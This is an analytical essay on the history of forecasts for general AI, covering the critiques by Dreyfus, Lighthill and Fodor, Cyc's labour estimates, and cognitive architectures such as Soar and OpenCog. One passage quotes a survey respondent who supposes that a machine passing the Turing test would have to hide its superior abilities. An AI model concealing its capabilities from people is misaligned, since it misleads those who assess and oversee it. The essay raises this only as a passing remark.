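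The closely related first-step fallacy, which Dreyfus credited Bar-Hillel with naming, misled the founders. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) remarked that if any movement toward the goal counted as progress, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon. The comparison illustrates that early progress doesn't guarantee success, but methods that do succeed also begin with small steps. To show that AI researchers were on the wrong path, a critic needs some reason to think that their method would stop making progress before it reached the goal.

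Bar-Hillel had such a reason, and his forecast held for more than half a century. Macklovitch (1996) still sided with him in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*. Today's language models do interpret "pen" as a playpen, because they learned enough about boxes and pens from text, without anyone writing the encyclopedia. Bar-Hillel had listed machines that learn to translate among the problems worth studying, but he did not suggest that learning might supply the missing knowledge.

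### Dreyfus and the background

Dreyfus gave a more general reason for thinking that the method would run out. His view is a form of holism, meaning that the parts of a situation get their significance from the whole. The argument, which he developed further in *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972), has four premises:

1. A digital computer can use only information that someone has made explicit and unambiguous.
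2. In everyday life any fact may turn out to matter, so nobody can list the relevant ones in advance.
3. Rules for selecting the relevant facts don't solve this, because the computer needs further rules to tell it which rules apply in the present context, and so on without end.
4. People avoid the regress because they are already in a situation, which their bodies, needs and skills make meaningful before they begin to reason.

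His example was betting on horses. A bettor can usually decide from a horse's age, jockey and past results, but the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner. People keep such possibilities at the edge of awareness and notice when one becomes important. A program would have to either check them all and never finish, or ignore them and sometimes lose to an intelligent person.

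From this Dreyfus derived a separate forecast for each of four areas of intelligent activity.

| Area | Examples | Forecast for digital computers, 1965 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memorizing nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Programmable | Programs already did this |
| Simple formal problems | Checkers, reading a typed page | Progress likely | Correct; a program solved checkers in 2007 |
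| Complex formal problems | Chess, Go | Success only to a small extent | Programs beat leading champions at chess in 1997 and Go in 2016 |
| Everyday, nonformal activity | Understanding language, recognizing distorted patterns | No program possible | Hand-written programs made little headway; learned systems succeeded |

The MIT researcher Seymour Papert wrote the angriest reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He mocked the claim that an arm controlled by a digital computer could not be expected to move fast enough for table tennis. More seriously, he accused Dreyfus of concluding that no algorithm existed because he could not imagine one. This is a good objection to the last row of the table, where Dreyfus ruled out every possible program, but it has less force against his doubts about the programs researchers were actually writing.

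Premises 2 and 3 still explain well why hand-written rules struggled with ordinary life. Premise 1 was the weak one, because nobody has to make a neural network's knowledge explicit, even though its input is explicit digits, like any other program's. Training adjusts very many parameters until the output improves, and no single parameter has to express a fact or a rule. Premise 4 now looks too strong as well, at least for language, because language models acquired much of the background without a human body or human needs.

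Dreyfus did not rule out intelligent machines. He accepted that a computer could in principle simulate the brain's physics, but thought the calculation would take far too long. Like Claude Shannon, he thought language and pattern recognition might need a computer without simple, single-purpose components. Something like that computer now exists, but as a program running on digital chips. In 1972 he considered whether a computer could become intelligent by learning, like Turing's child machine. He said the question was beyond the psychology and computer techniques of the time, though he suspected that learning required the same human capacities as mature thought.

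Hubert Dreyfus's holism was compatible with some kinds of AI research. An essay he wrote with his brother Stuart describes a school of researchers who simulated neurons, relied on statistics and saw their work as "idealized, holistic neuroscience". But in the 1992 edition of his book, he questioned whether neural networks would generalize as people do unless they shared human needs and bodies.

### Lighthill and the broken bridge

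Britain's Science Research Council asked Lighthill, an outsider to AI, for an independent view of the field. After two months of reading and correspondence, he divided AI in the *Lighthill Report* (1973) into advanced automation, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and a "bridge" between the two. He called the bridge "building robots", but he also included in it programs that played chess, discussed toy blocks or tried to solve problems in general.

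He observed that programs succeeded when programmers built in detailed human knowledge of one subject. DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory data, depended on a careful study of chemistry. Programs meant to be general failed because of the combinatorial explosion, which got worse as they had more knowledge to search. If this continued, research on the bridge would give neither side a general method.

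Lighthill therefore expected the field to split over the next 25 years. Automation would merge with engineering, brain modeling would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and the bridge would lose first its prestige and then its funding. He reported that most people who had studied the work thought it unrealistic to expect a general system that could learn and organize a large body of knowledge in the twentieth century, and he refused to speculate beyond that. Scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill's forecast proved correct, since neither had happened by 2000.

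Lighthill expected each specialty to advance faster by staying close to its own application and denied only that the specialties shared a useful core, so he was hardly a holist about automation. His forecast about funding is also a weak test of his reasoning, because he was advising the funders. British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade after his report. The United States is a fairer test, since Donald Michie, who founded the Edinburgh AI group, estimated that the American effort was at least twenty times the British one. American researchers had not built a general-purpose intelligence by 2000 either.

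The council published several replies along with the report. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist, argued that Lighthill's bridge was in fact basic research into the mechanisms of intelligent behavior, and that nobody could yet know how far or how soon heuristics would overcome the combinatorial explosion. But he conceded to the holists that a program cannot finish analyzing a sentence's grammar before it starts on the meaning, because it needs each to work out the other. The computer scientist Roger Needham, who largely agreed with Lighthill, replied that this idea was not new even when he first met it sixteen years earlier. Critics and defenders of AI thus agreed that understanding language does not divide into a neat sequence of stages, but disagreed about whether programmers could cope with that.

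In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, John McCarthy objected that Lighthill had left out AI's main subject, which he said was the structure of information and of problem solving, whether the solver was a person or a machine. Any solver has to pick out the relevant information and divide a problem into weakly connected subproblems. Dividing problems this way is close to Simon's idea of near decomposability, applied to problems instead of minds. McCarthy's argument is a good answer to the charge that AI had no subject of its own, but it doesn't answer Dreyfus, who doubted that anyone could program a computer to pick out the relevant information.

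McCarthy admitted that belief in a single general formalism, such as the General Problem Solver, had led some researchers to publish predictions with specific dates. He thought some such formalism would probably work eventually, but asked the inventors to express their hopes more cautiously. He expected master-level chess to require programs that recognized patterns in positions, and he saw no way to predict when this would happen. He had nevertheless bet £250 on faster progress by 1978, and lost.

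Dreyfus also thought strong chess needed more than search. He distinguished "zeroing in" on a promising part of the board from "counting out" the possible moves, and believed computers could only count out. Counting out turned out to be nearly enough for chess, because Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second. Go required something closer to zeroing in. AlphaGo, which won in 2016, used trained networks to pick out promising moves and then searched among them.

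### Fodor's two kinds of thinking

Fodor drew the boundary inside the mind, between perception and general reasoning. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) he relied partly on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Because the lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them, Fodor inferred that vision has no access to what the person knows, and is therefore a module in his strict sense.

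Dreyfus had used the same illusion to argue for holism. He wrote that a machine scanning the drawing point by point would find the lines equal, whereas people see each line under the influence of its surroundings. The two arguments are compatible because vision may be holistic internally but largely isolated from other thinking, which is how Simon described a part of a nearly decomposable system.

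Fodor thought that reasoning about what to believe is not sealed off from the rest of what a person knows, for two reasons. Any belief may bear on any other, so a discovery in botany could in principle matter to astronomy. And how plausible a belief is depends on properties of the whole set of beliefs, such as how simple the set would be if it included that belief. He also held that computation, as psychologists understood it, responds only to the local form of each representation. A program would therefore have to search all its stored information before each conclusion, or search a small part and risk missing something relevant. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), he took AI's failure to reproduce common sense as evidence for this view.

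Fodor predicted that computational theories would continue to explain perception but would stall on general reasoning. His forecast was mainly about psychology, and he gave no date. Steven Pinker replied in 2005 that Fodor was holding individual minds to the standard of science, in which many people take centuries to find the right connections. Ordinary people miss relevant facts all the time, so a machine could match them without searching everything.

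Fodor was right about the order. Networks became good at recognizing objects in photographs about ten years before they could hold a general conversation, but they did not stall in between. Any earlier word in the text can affect the next word a language model produces, as can a large share of what the model learned in training, without a search through separate beliefs. This doesn't show that language models weigh evidence as well as a good scientist, but computation can evidently draw on a great deal of knowledge at once. Fodor had less excuse than Bar-Hillel for overlooking this possibility, because he knew about neural networks and had argued in 1988, with Zenon Pylyshyn, that they were a poor model of thought.

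### Can "not by this method" give a date?

Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists, who spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold. He pointed out that physicists eventually did it by working on the atomic nucleus. Someone who understood exactly why alchemy failed could have correctly predicted that the alchemists would make no gold, but could not have used that understanding to predict when nuclear physics would arrive.

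The same problem affects AGI forecasts. Suppose that hand-written rules and learning are two independent routes to AGI, and that the wait for each follows an exponential distribution with a median of 20 years. The median wait for AGI is then 10 years. A critic who proves that hand-written rules will never work raises it to 20. If the median wait for learning is 200 years instead, the same proof raises the forecast from about 18 years to 200. The effect of the proof therefore depends on the wait for learning, which the critic has not discussed.

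Dreyfus and Bar-Hillel therefore had good grounds for rejecting short schedules that relied on hand-written rules, but almost no basis for estimating how long AGI would take by any method. Lighthill did make a forecast for a specific period, but he extrapolated it from past results. He expected little from the bridge in the next 25 years because the previous 25 had been disappointing. Someone who believed that intelligence had many separable parts could have made the same forecast from the same record.

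Holism can even be a reason to expect AGI sooner. If language, common sense and reasoning cannot exist apart, they should arrive at about the same time, and one advance that delivers them all should take less time than a separate discovery for each. None of the four critics drew this conclusion, but several abilities did arrive roughly together when a single kind of training produced systems that could translate, summarize, answer questions and use a fair amount of common sense.

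## What schedules followed from treating intelligence as stored knowledge?

Dreyfus argued that nobody could list in advance all the facts that might matter in everyday life. Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist who treated intelligence mainly as a store of knowledge, thought in the 1980s that the list had about a million entries and that a team could type them in within a decade. Researchers who shared this view could estimate when machines would know as much as people by multiplying the number of facts by the time needed to enter each one.

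### How an expert system works

The model for this approach was the expert system, which consists of if-then rules and a short general program, called an inference engine, that applies them. Here are three rules for a medical system. The first follows an example in Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd's *CYC* (1985), and the other two are simplified illustrations.

1. If the doctor asks whether the patient has a symptom and the answer is yes, then the patient has that symptom.
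2. If the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, then meningitis is possible.
3. If meningitis is possible, then test the spinal fluid.

Suppose the question is whether to test the spinal fluid. The engine finds rule 3, which recommends the test if meningitis is possible, so it looks for a rule that would establish that. Rule 2 would, if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, and rule 1 lets the engine have the doctor ask about both. If the patient says yes to both, the engine recommends the test. It can also explain the recommendation by listing the rules it used.

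Builders expected such systems to grow steadily because the rules seemed separable. A specialist could add a rule about measles without touching the rules about meningitis, and could correct a mistake by adding another. In Simon's terms, each rule was a stable assembly that survived interruptions. Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped build DENDRAL, described this growth in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987, expanded 1991). They wrote that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence at many useful tasks, and that adding as many again took a system much of the way to full expertise.

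Feigenbaum's central claim was that knowledge matters more than the method of reasoning. Lenat and Feigenbaum called this the Knowledge Principle, which holds that a system performs well "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". They also proposed, more tentatively, that intelligence does not require any sophisticated, undiscovered method of control. Their best evidence was DENDRAL's work on a molecule with the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, in which each additional source of knowledge reduced the number of structures the program had to consider.

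| Knowledge added | Structures remaining |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| Basic principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting magnetic resonance data | 1 |

The example shows convincingly that knowledge can replace search, but it gives little reason to expect steady growth. The fourth source eliminated only 16 percent of the remaining structures, while the fifth eliminated all but one of more than a million. Nobody could have predicted the fifth source's effect by extrapolating from the first four.

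### Two national programs

Japan's government began its ten-year Fifth Generation project in 1982. The engineers planned parallel computers that would perform at least 100 million logical inferences a second using large stores of knowledge, and they hoped these machines would translate and converse in ordinary language. By 1992 they had built parallel machines of roughly the planned speed, but no program that could converse like a person. The Knowledge Principle explains this result quite well, since faster inference does not supply missing facts.

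American officials worried that the project would threaten their country's lead in computing (Nilsson 2013, *DARPA's Strategic Computing Program*). In October 1983, DARPA, the US military's research agency, published its own plan, *Strategic Computing*, which estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. The plan described an expert system as the codification of "any process that people use to reason, plan, or make decisions", and it measured the ambition of its goals partly by the number of rules.

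| System | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| Average expert system in 1983 | 2,000 |
| Navigation for a driverless vehicle | 6,500 |
| Battle management for a carrier group | 20,000 |
| General goal for expert systems | 30,000 |

DARPA obtained the figure for the vehicle by scaling up from laboratory experiments. But it warned in the plan that later rules would be more complex than those of 1983 and would apply in vastly more complex contexts. A system of 30,000 rules would therefore be more than fifteen times as hard to build as an average one, and nobody knew how much harder.

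DARPA's plan set targets for separate abilities by fiscal year. Vision was to progress from simple terrain in 1986 to reconnaissance in a changing environment in 1992, and speech recognition from 100 words to 10,000 over the same period. A system that could discuss plans with several users was due in 1993. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, quoted in Knowledge's online encyclopedia article *Strategic Computing Initiative*, wrote that the intended machine would "see, hear, speak, and think like a human", but the dated targets were narrower. The plan compared the vehicle's vision and motor control with those of lower animals, so it should not count as a forecast of AGI by 1993.

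DARPA spent over $1 billion on the program between 1983 and 1993, according to War on the Rocks, and by the late 1980s the results were clearly going to fall short. Speech recognition came closest to meeting its schedule. By the mid-1990s, research systems could recognize vocabularies of more than 10,000 words, but they used statistical models trained on recordings instead of rules written by experts. Driverless vehicles first completed a long desert course in a DARPA contest in 2005.

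### Thirty thousand encyclopedia articles

Lenat thought that expert systems had too little knowledge outside their own fields. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin-disease program that examines an old car with reddish spots and diagnoses measles. Even the rule about asking a patient for symptoms has many exceptions, because the patient may misunderstand the question, forget or lie. An expert system's builders would have to discover these exceptions one by one.

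Lenat and colleagues wanted their program, Cyc, to work out the exceptions to rules. If Cyc's knowledge base included the facts that asking is a form of communication and that communication fails when one person doesn't understand the other, it could derive an exception to every rule that involves asking. A shared store of common sense would therefore make each specialized rule easier to write.

It might also connect expert systems to each other. Lenat and Feigenbaum reported that the dream of linking hundreds of them had failed because each relied on its own simplifications. In their example, a hole is accidentally drilled through the base plate of a milling machine. A person realizes that the machine can still cut large parts, although small ones might fall through. A typical scheduling program describes the machine at a single level of detail and can't adapt. So rules looked separable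 largely because each system covered only one narrow field.

Lenat started Cyc, named after "encyclopedia", in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. His team entered what an article stated and then, more importantly, what its author assumed readers already knew. For three sentences about coke, the fuel made from coal, they noted that half a piece of coke is still coke, and that industrial products are normally worth more than the materials used to make them. Each such fact may need others to explain it. Lenat and colleagues acknowledged that this could lead to an infinite regress like the one Dreyfus had described, but found that in practice it soon ended in basic facts about motivation, economics and everyday physics.

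They planned to encode about 400 very different articles themselves. Between 1988 and 1993, a team of 10 to 50 people would then add the rest of a one-volume encyclopedia by copying the closest existing entry and editing it, so that pewter, for example, could serve as the model for another alloy. Most articles were one paragraph long, and the team assumed that each person would enter one paragraph a day. With about 200 working days in a year,

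30,000 articles × 1 day ÷ 200 days per year = 150 person-years.

This plan does not contain the estimate of 250,000 rules and 350 person-years that later writers often attribute to it, or the estimate of 1,000 person-years or more that appears in the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG).

In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum counted frames instead of articles. A frame is a record of what the system knows about one concept, and at 30 frames per article the encyclopedia would need 900,000. They rounded this to a million and estimated the work would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. They supported the total with Minsky's calculation that a person who formed four long-term memories an hour would have 800,000 after the 200,000 hours from birth to adulthood. But the agreement between the two totals is weak evidence, because nobody had shown that a memory contains about as much as a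 frame.

Typing was the first of three stages. In the second, which would also last about a decade, Cyc would learn mainly by reading. It would then have "human-level breadth and depth of knowledge", which would put that milestone in the mid-2000s. In the third stage it would make discoveries of its own. Human-level knowledge is a narrower milestone than AGI because it leaves out much of what people can do. Lenat and Feigenbaum were less confident in the schedule than in their principles, claiming only a "moderate basis" for the three stages and suggestive evidence that the program might be possible before 2000.

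### Why the multiplication failed

Cyc's later history provides a check on these estimates. In *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989), Lenat reported half a million entries and expected ten times as many by mid-1990 and a hundred times as many by the end of 1994. In *CYC* (1995), he reported about a million axioms entered by hand. Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) quotes the final totals from an essay by Yuxi Liu, who studied the project's archives.

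| Date | Amount of knowledge | Labor | When learning would take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987, planned | 1 million frames | 200 person-years | After about a decade |
| 1989, planned | 50 million entries | Not stated | Around the end of 1994 |
| 1995, achieved | 1 million axioms | 100 person-years | Still expected |
| Eventual total | 30 million assertions | 2,000 person-years | It never did |

The project eventually used ten times the labor estimated in 1987 and, at $200 million, four times the money. The estimate failed mainly because nobody knew how many items would be enough. Data entry does not appear to have been slower than expected. The team averaged about 10,000 axioms per person-year up to 1995 and about 15,000 assertions per person-year over the whole project, though these units are not strictly comparable.

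The number of assertions a system needs depends partly on how people write the knowledge down. Cyc included about a thousand occupations, and Lenat pointed out that it did not need a million rules such as "doctors are rarely plumbers". One general rule about unrelated professions, plus about a thousand rules listing which occupations are special cases of others, covered the same facts. He therefore called the exact number of assertions a red herring. This is a fair reply to critics who judge Cyc by its size, but it also undermines his own forecasts, which started from such numbers.

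The estimate also relied on a guess about how quickly the need for new common sense would decline. In 1985 an average article required dozens of new common-sense frames. Lenat and colleagues expected this to fall to one frame per ten articles after the first few thousand articles. For 30,000 articles, Cyc would need 720,000 new frames at two dozen per article, but only 3,000 at the lower rate. Lenat reported in 1989 that each new fact was taking less work to enter, but this was little help in estimating how many more facts Cyc would need.

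Rules also interacted. One of Cyc's assertions was that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, which is false during heart surgery. At first the team gave each assertion a numerical degree of certainty. Lenat explained that people using such numbers end up adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule override another, which becomes unmanageable with dozens of people and hundreds of thousands of rules. The team dropped most of the numbers and assigned each assertion to one or more contexts, such as a wedding or a business meeting. Lenat compared contexts to the plates in a suit of armor, which meet at only a few joints. He was in effect trying to make common sense nearly decomposable, after finding that it wasn't as people had entered it.

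Multiplying items by days leaves out the work these interactions create. A million entries can form about a trillion ordered pairs. Lenat and Feigenbaum mentioned this as a source of new inferences, but each pair is also a possible conflict. If each new entry must be checked against even a small fixed share of the existing ones, the total work grows with the square of the number of entries. Dividing the entries into contexts reduces the checking, but someone still has to design the contexts and decide what carries over from one to another.

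The largest error concerned learning. Lenat argued that people learn by connecting new facts to old ones, so a program that knows more should learn faster. At some point, learning from text would take less effort than typing facts in by hand. If he was right, such a point may exist, but Lenat and Feigenbaum had no measurements to locate it. In 1989 Lenat offered a tongue-in-cheek date of September 1, 1994, ten years after the project began. In *CYC*, Lenat and Guha (1990) argued that the project might be complete within five years, and in 1995 Lenat wrote that Cyc was moving toward the transition to learning from text. When the transition did not happen, he could always suppose that Cyc still knew too little, so the missed dates did not refute his theory.

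### Lenat's defense and the language models

According to Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable*, Lenat initially estimated that Cyc would take twenty years and had a 10 to 20 percent chance of working. His dates are then best read as estimates of when Cyc would succeed if it succeeded at all. This is a reasonable defense of the original gamble, but a weaker defense of the 1989 article, where he stated plainly what he expected by 1994.

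He also defended Cyc's contents in Cognitive World, contrasting the 70 billion things that Google said its search bar could draw on with Cyc's 15 million, most of which were general, such as the rule that anyone who owns a thing owns its parts. Cyc did find practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic that used Cyc to find patients for clinical studies and explain each selection step by step. Reasoning that can be inspected is an advantage in medicine, but it is not evidence that Cyc was close to learning by itself.

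Lenat's strongest argument was that he had no alternative in 1984. He and his colleagues wrote that an online encyclopedia would be of little use because the AI of the time could extract almost nothing from raw text. They were right, and this remained broadly true for decades.

Language models later acquired much of this knowledge by learning to predict the next word in large collections of text. In 1995 Lenat asked how a program could tell who "they" are in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", and wrote that statistics could not settle such questions. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 correctly answered about 88 percent of a standard set of 273 similar questions without special training, although some had appeared in the text it learned from. Current models routinely handle Lenat's own examples.

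GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 2 billion paragraphs of 100 words each. At Cyc's planned rate of one paragraph per person per day, entering them by hand would take about 11 million person-years. Much of that text is repetitive, so this figure doesn't measure how much common sense there is, but it shows that a learning system could use far more material than any team could have typed.

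Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that a generally capable system would need a great deal of knowledge about the world. Wolfram (2023) still agreed wholeheartedly with Lenat about this in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*. But Lenat and Feigenbaum expected knowledge to come first and make learning possible, whereas language models acquired knowledge and the ability to use it through the same training. In 1987 they listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among wishful thoughts. Their schedule depended on how fast people could type and did not account for cheaper computing or the amount of text people would later put online.

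## What did plans to build a mind from modules promise?

Lenat's team spent most of its effort on what a mind knows. Other researchers worked on the machinery that stores and uses knowledge, and tried to design it for a whole mind at once. Such a design, called a cognitive architecture, also gives a forecaster a list of components to finish. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, said in 2006 that finishing them might take ten years if people tried hard enough. Several other designers gave no date.

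### One decision in Soar

Allen Newell began building the Soar architecture with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom in the early 1980s. *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) traces the project's goal to the General Problem Solver, Newell's first attempt at one system that could model human behavior in many fields.

Soar has three kinds of long-term memory, which hold rules for what to do, general facts, and records of past experiences. A separate working memory holds a description of the present situation. *Score* (2023), a paper about rule engines, divides Soar's operation into a repeating cycle of five phases. *NL2GenSym* (2025) illustrates the cycle with a water jug puzzle. In one version, Soar must use a five-gallon jug, a three-gallon jug and a tap to get exactly one gallon into the small jug.

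1. **Input.** Soar records in working memory that both jugs are empty.
2. **Elaboration.** Every rule that matches the situation fires. Rules can add detail to the description and propose actions, which Soar's designers call operators. Here they propose filling the large jug and filling the small one.
3. **Decision.** Soar compares the operators, using any stored preferences, and selects one.
4. **Application.** Soar carries out the operator by changing working memory, which now shows three gallons in the small jug.
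5. **Output.** Soar sends any resulting command to the outside world, and the cycle begins again.

If Soar has no preference for either jug, the third phase fails and Soar reaches an impasse. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) explains that Soar then creates a substate, a smaller problem whose goal is to settle the choice, and runs the same cycle inside it. It might try both options there and find that filling the small jug first solves the puzzle in four moves, while filling the large one first takes at least six. Soar then returns to the original problem with a preference. A process called chunking also stores the result as a new rule, so the same impasse won't occur again.

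Soar uses the same memories, cycle and chunking for every task, and only its knowledge changes. Someone who trusted this design could conclude that the mechanism was almost finished, even though Soar still needed a source for its rules and chunking can only save solutions that Soar can already find. Simon writes that Newell regarded Soar as the next step, "not as the final answer", which gives no basis for predicting when artificial general intelligence would arrive.

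### Many agents or a few layers

Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) described the mind as a huge number of agents, each too simple to be intelligent, with no central cycle. When a child stacks blocks, an agent named Builder calls on Begin to choose a place for the tower, Add to put on another block, and End to decide when the tower is high enough. Add in turn calls on Find, Get and Put. Minsky thought intelligence came from the variety of such agents and that no single principle would explain it.

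Minsky no longer expected success within a generation. In an interview published in 1997, he described existing programs as collections of specialists in small domains and thought the field had made little progress toward general intelligence. In 2003 Wired reported that he had told a Boston University audience that AI had been "brain-dead" since the 1970s. He had already believed in "compartments of intellect" when he made his optimistic forecast in 1967. He still believed that the parts existed, but he had changed his mind about how hard they were to build and combine.

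In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected the usual division of the mind into a sequence of modules, with one that perceives, another that reasons and a third that acts. He instead built his robots in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors and produced a whole behavior. In one robot, the first layer avoided obstacles, the second made the robot wander, and the third sent it toward distant places. A higher layer could override a lower one, but the lower one would still work alone.

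Brooks's group tested each layer in the real world before adding another, so they had a working robot at every stage. This method meets the condition in Simon's parable better than most designs do, because engineers can test whether a robot avoids chairs before they build the rest of its mind. The approach led to useful machines. iRobot, which Brooks cofounded, began selling the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002.

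Like Moravec, Brooks thought that moving and reacting were the hard part, and he expected language and reasoning to be fairly simple once machines could move and react well. Language models later learned to converse without first learning to move, so this order was not necessary. Brooks expected progress to be slow, and in January 2018 he predicted that no robot would seem as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048.

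### Ten years, if people really tried

Goertzel's project, OpenCog, combines methods that other groups developed separately. Programs for logical reasoning, pattern recognition and simulated evolution all read from and add to one large graph of facts and relationships. In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, Goertzel (2017) describes the benefit he hoped for, cognitive synergy, in which several processes that control the same system help each other past bottlenecks. For example, a reasoning program with too many possible inferences might use a pattern finder to choose the promising ones.

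A forecaster who has a list of components can treat AGI as an engineering project whose length depends on staff and money. In his 2006 talk, Goertzel argued that people could reach the singularity within a decade if they really tried, as Chace recounts in *Never work with children or animals … or humans*. Goertzel expects the singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, to follow AGI, so AGI would have had to come even sooner. OpenCog's published roadmap later scheduled full human-level AGI for 2019 to 2021.

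Three more of his forecasts appear in Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020), in the title of a 2023 talk listed by the Stiles-Nicholson Brain Institute in Florida, and in Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'*.

| Goertzel's forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2006: singularity within ten years, if people really try | 2016 | Did not happen |
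| OpenCog roadmap: human-level AGI | 2019–2021 | Did not happen |
| 2020: AGI in five to seven years, with reasonable funding | 2025–2027 | One year left |
| 2023: AGI five years away | 2028 | Open |
| 2024: AGI most likely in 2029 or 2030, possibly 2027 | 2029–2030 | Open |

Between 2006 and 2024, his expected date slipped from 2016 to about 2029 or 2030, roughly nine months for every year that passed. The roadmap is the clearest failure. The first and third forecasts were conditional, so a missed date does not strictly refute them.

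AGI in 2029 would do little to support the original reasoning either. Goertzel told TechRadar that his estimate of three to five years roughly matched that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had reached 2029 largely by extrapolating the growth of computing power. No OpenCog system is among the leading general-purpose systems of 2026.

### A survey with dates and a map without them

Goertzel's confidence in combining methods was common among people who worked on AGI at the time. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 AGI conference. A majority favored an integrative approach over any one technique. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* lists the respondents' median dates for a machine passing the Turing test as 2020 for a 10 percent chance, 2040 for 50 percent and 2075 for 90 percent. Most respondents worked on AI and had chosen to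 attend a conference about AGI, so they were probably more optimistic than other researchers.

GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test in 2025, fifteen years before the median date given by the survey's respondents. But the organizers had encouraged respondents who asked about the test to imagine one lasting an hour, because a chatbot might pass a shorter one by tricks. Few respondents had strongly backed neural networks or any other single technique, yet GPT-4.5's abilities came mainly from training one large neural network.

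They also disagreed about which abilities would come first. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) quotes one who thought that Nobel-quality science might be easier than the Turing test, since a machine would have to hide its superior abilities to pass for a person. Another pointed out that progress in language processing might let a program pass a third-grade exam without having a third grader's intelligence, which is a good reason to be wary of treating a test score as evidence that part of a mind is finished.

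In October 2009 some of the same community met in Tennessee to plan a route to AGI. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) published the result in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. They listed 14 areas of competence, such as perception, memory, planning and social interaction, and proposed seven scenarios for testing them. In one, a robot enters an unfamiliar house, finds the kitchen and makes coffee. In another, a program must learn video games that its developers have never seen.

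They gave no dates and deliberately put the competencies in no order. Robotics researchers wanted to begin with perception and movement, and logicians with language and inference, so any order would have favored one group. They did suggest that a system's creators could claim interesting progress if it did well on tasks covering 25 percent of the areas, very substantial progress at 50 percent, and to be almost there at 90 percent.

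A long wait can remain even when most of the abilities have been achieved. In the model of ten independent abilities, the median wait is about 52 years for any nine of them and 78 for all ten, so the last ability takes a third of the time. Gruetzemacher (2019), in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*, reports that the workshop's organizers had hoped for more than a series of milestones. They left out dates, though, and so avoided a precision that their list could not justify.

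### Forty-five connections

A list of modules also leaves out the work of connecting them. n modules form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten modules have 45 possible connections and twenty have 190. Designers can avoid most of these by connecting every module to a shared store, such as Soar's working memory or OpenCog's graph. Ten modules then need only ten connections. But every module then depends on how the others write to the store, and a change in the store's format can affect them all.

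Repairs may also cause further damage. Suppose that a change to one module breaks each of the others with probability p, and that repairing a broken module is itself a change that can break others. Each change then causes (n − 1)p further changes on average. If this number is below one, the expected total, including the original change, is

1 / (1 − (n − 1)p).

With p at 5 percent, making one improvement takes about 1.8 changes on average in a project with ten modules and 20 in a project with twenty. At twenty-one modules the expected number is infinite, and engineers may spend all their time on repairs. Real projects are less regular than this, and good testing lowers p. Still, the calculation shows how a team could make steady progress on its first ten modules and then stall, even though no module had become harder to build. Relying on near-decomposability in effect means hoping that p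 stays small as the number of modules grows.

In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) report from experience that fitting a program tightly into OpenCog tended to take more work than preparing a similar one to run alone. Adams and colleagues quote a related warning from Laird and Robert Wray that an architecture that meets some of the requirements for AGI may not be extendable to the rest without losing the ones it already meets.

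Goertzel and Wigmore also gave a reason to expect little from an unfinished system. In their simplified example, AGI needs ten components, a system with eight is badly impaired, and one with six or seven can hardly do anything. On any particular test, a simple program written for that test will beat the unfinished system. They concluded that AGI researchers shouldn't worry much about a lack of impressive intermediate results.

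If Goertzel and Wigmore were right, it is very hard to see how anyone could have used OpenCog's progress to predict when AGI would arrive. A project with six of the ten correct components would perform about as badly as one with six wrong components. The dials on Simon's faulty safe click when they reach the correct setting, but Goertzel and Wigmore were describing a safe whose dials almost never click. Their argument excuses weak results, but it also removes the evidence that would justify a ten-year forecast.

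It is also hard to reconcile with the roadmap that Goertzel signed a year later. The two are consistent only if the share of components built can differ from the share of competencies demonstrated. A system might have 80 percent of its components but almost none of its competencies, then gain most of the competencies when the last components are added. The roadmap's percentage would then stay low for most of the project and be a poor guide to the time remaining.

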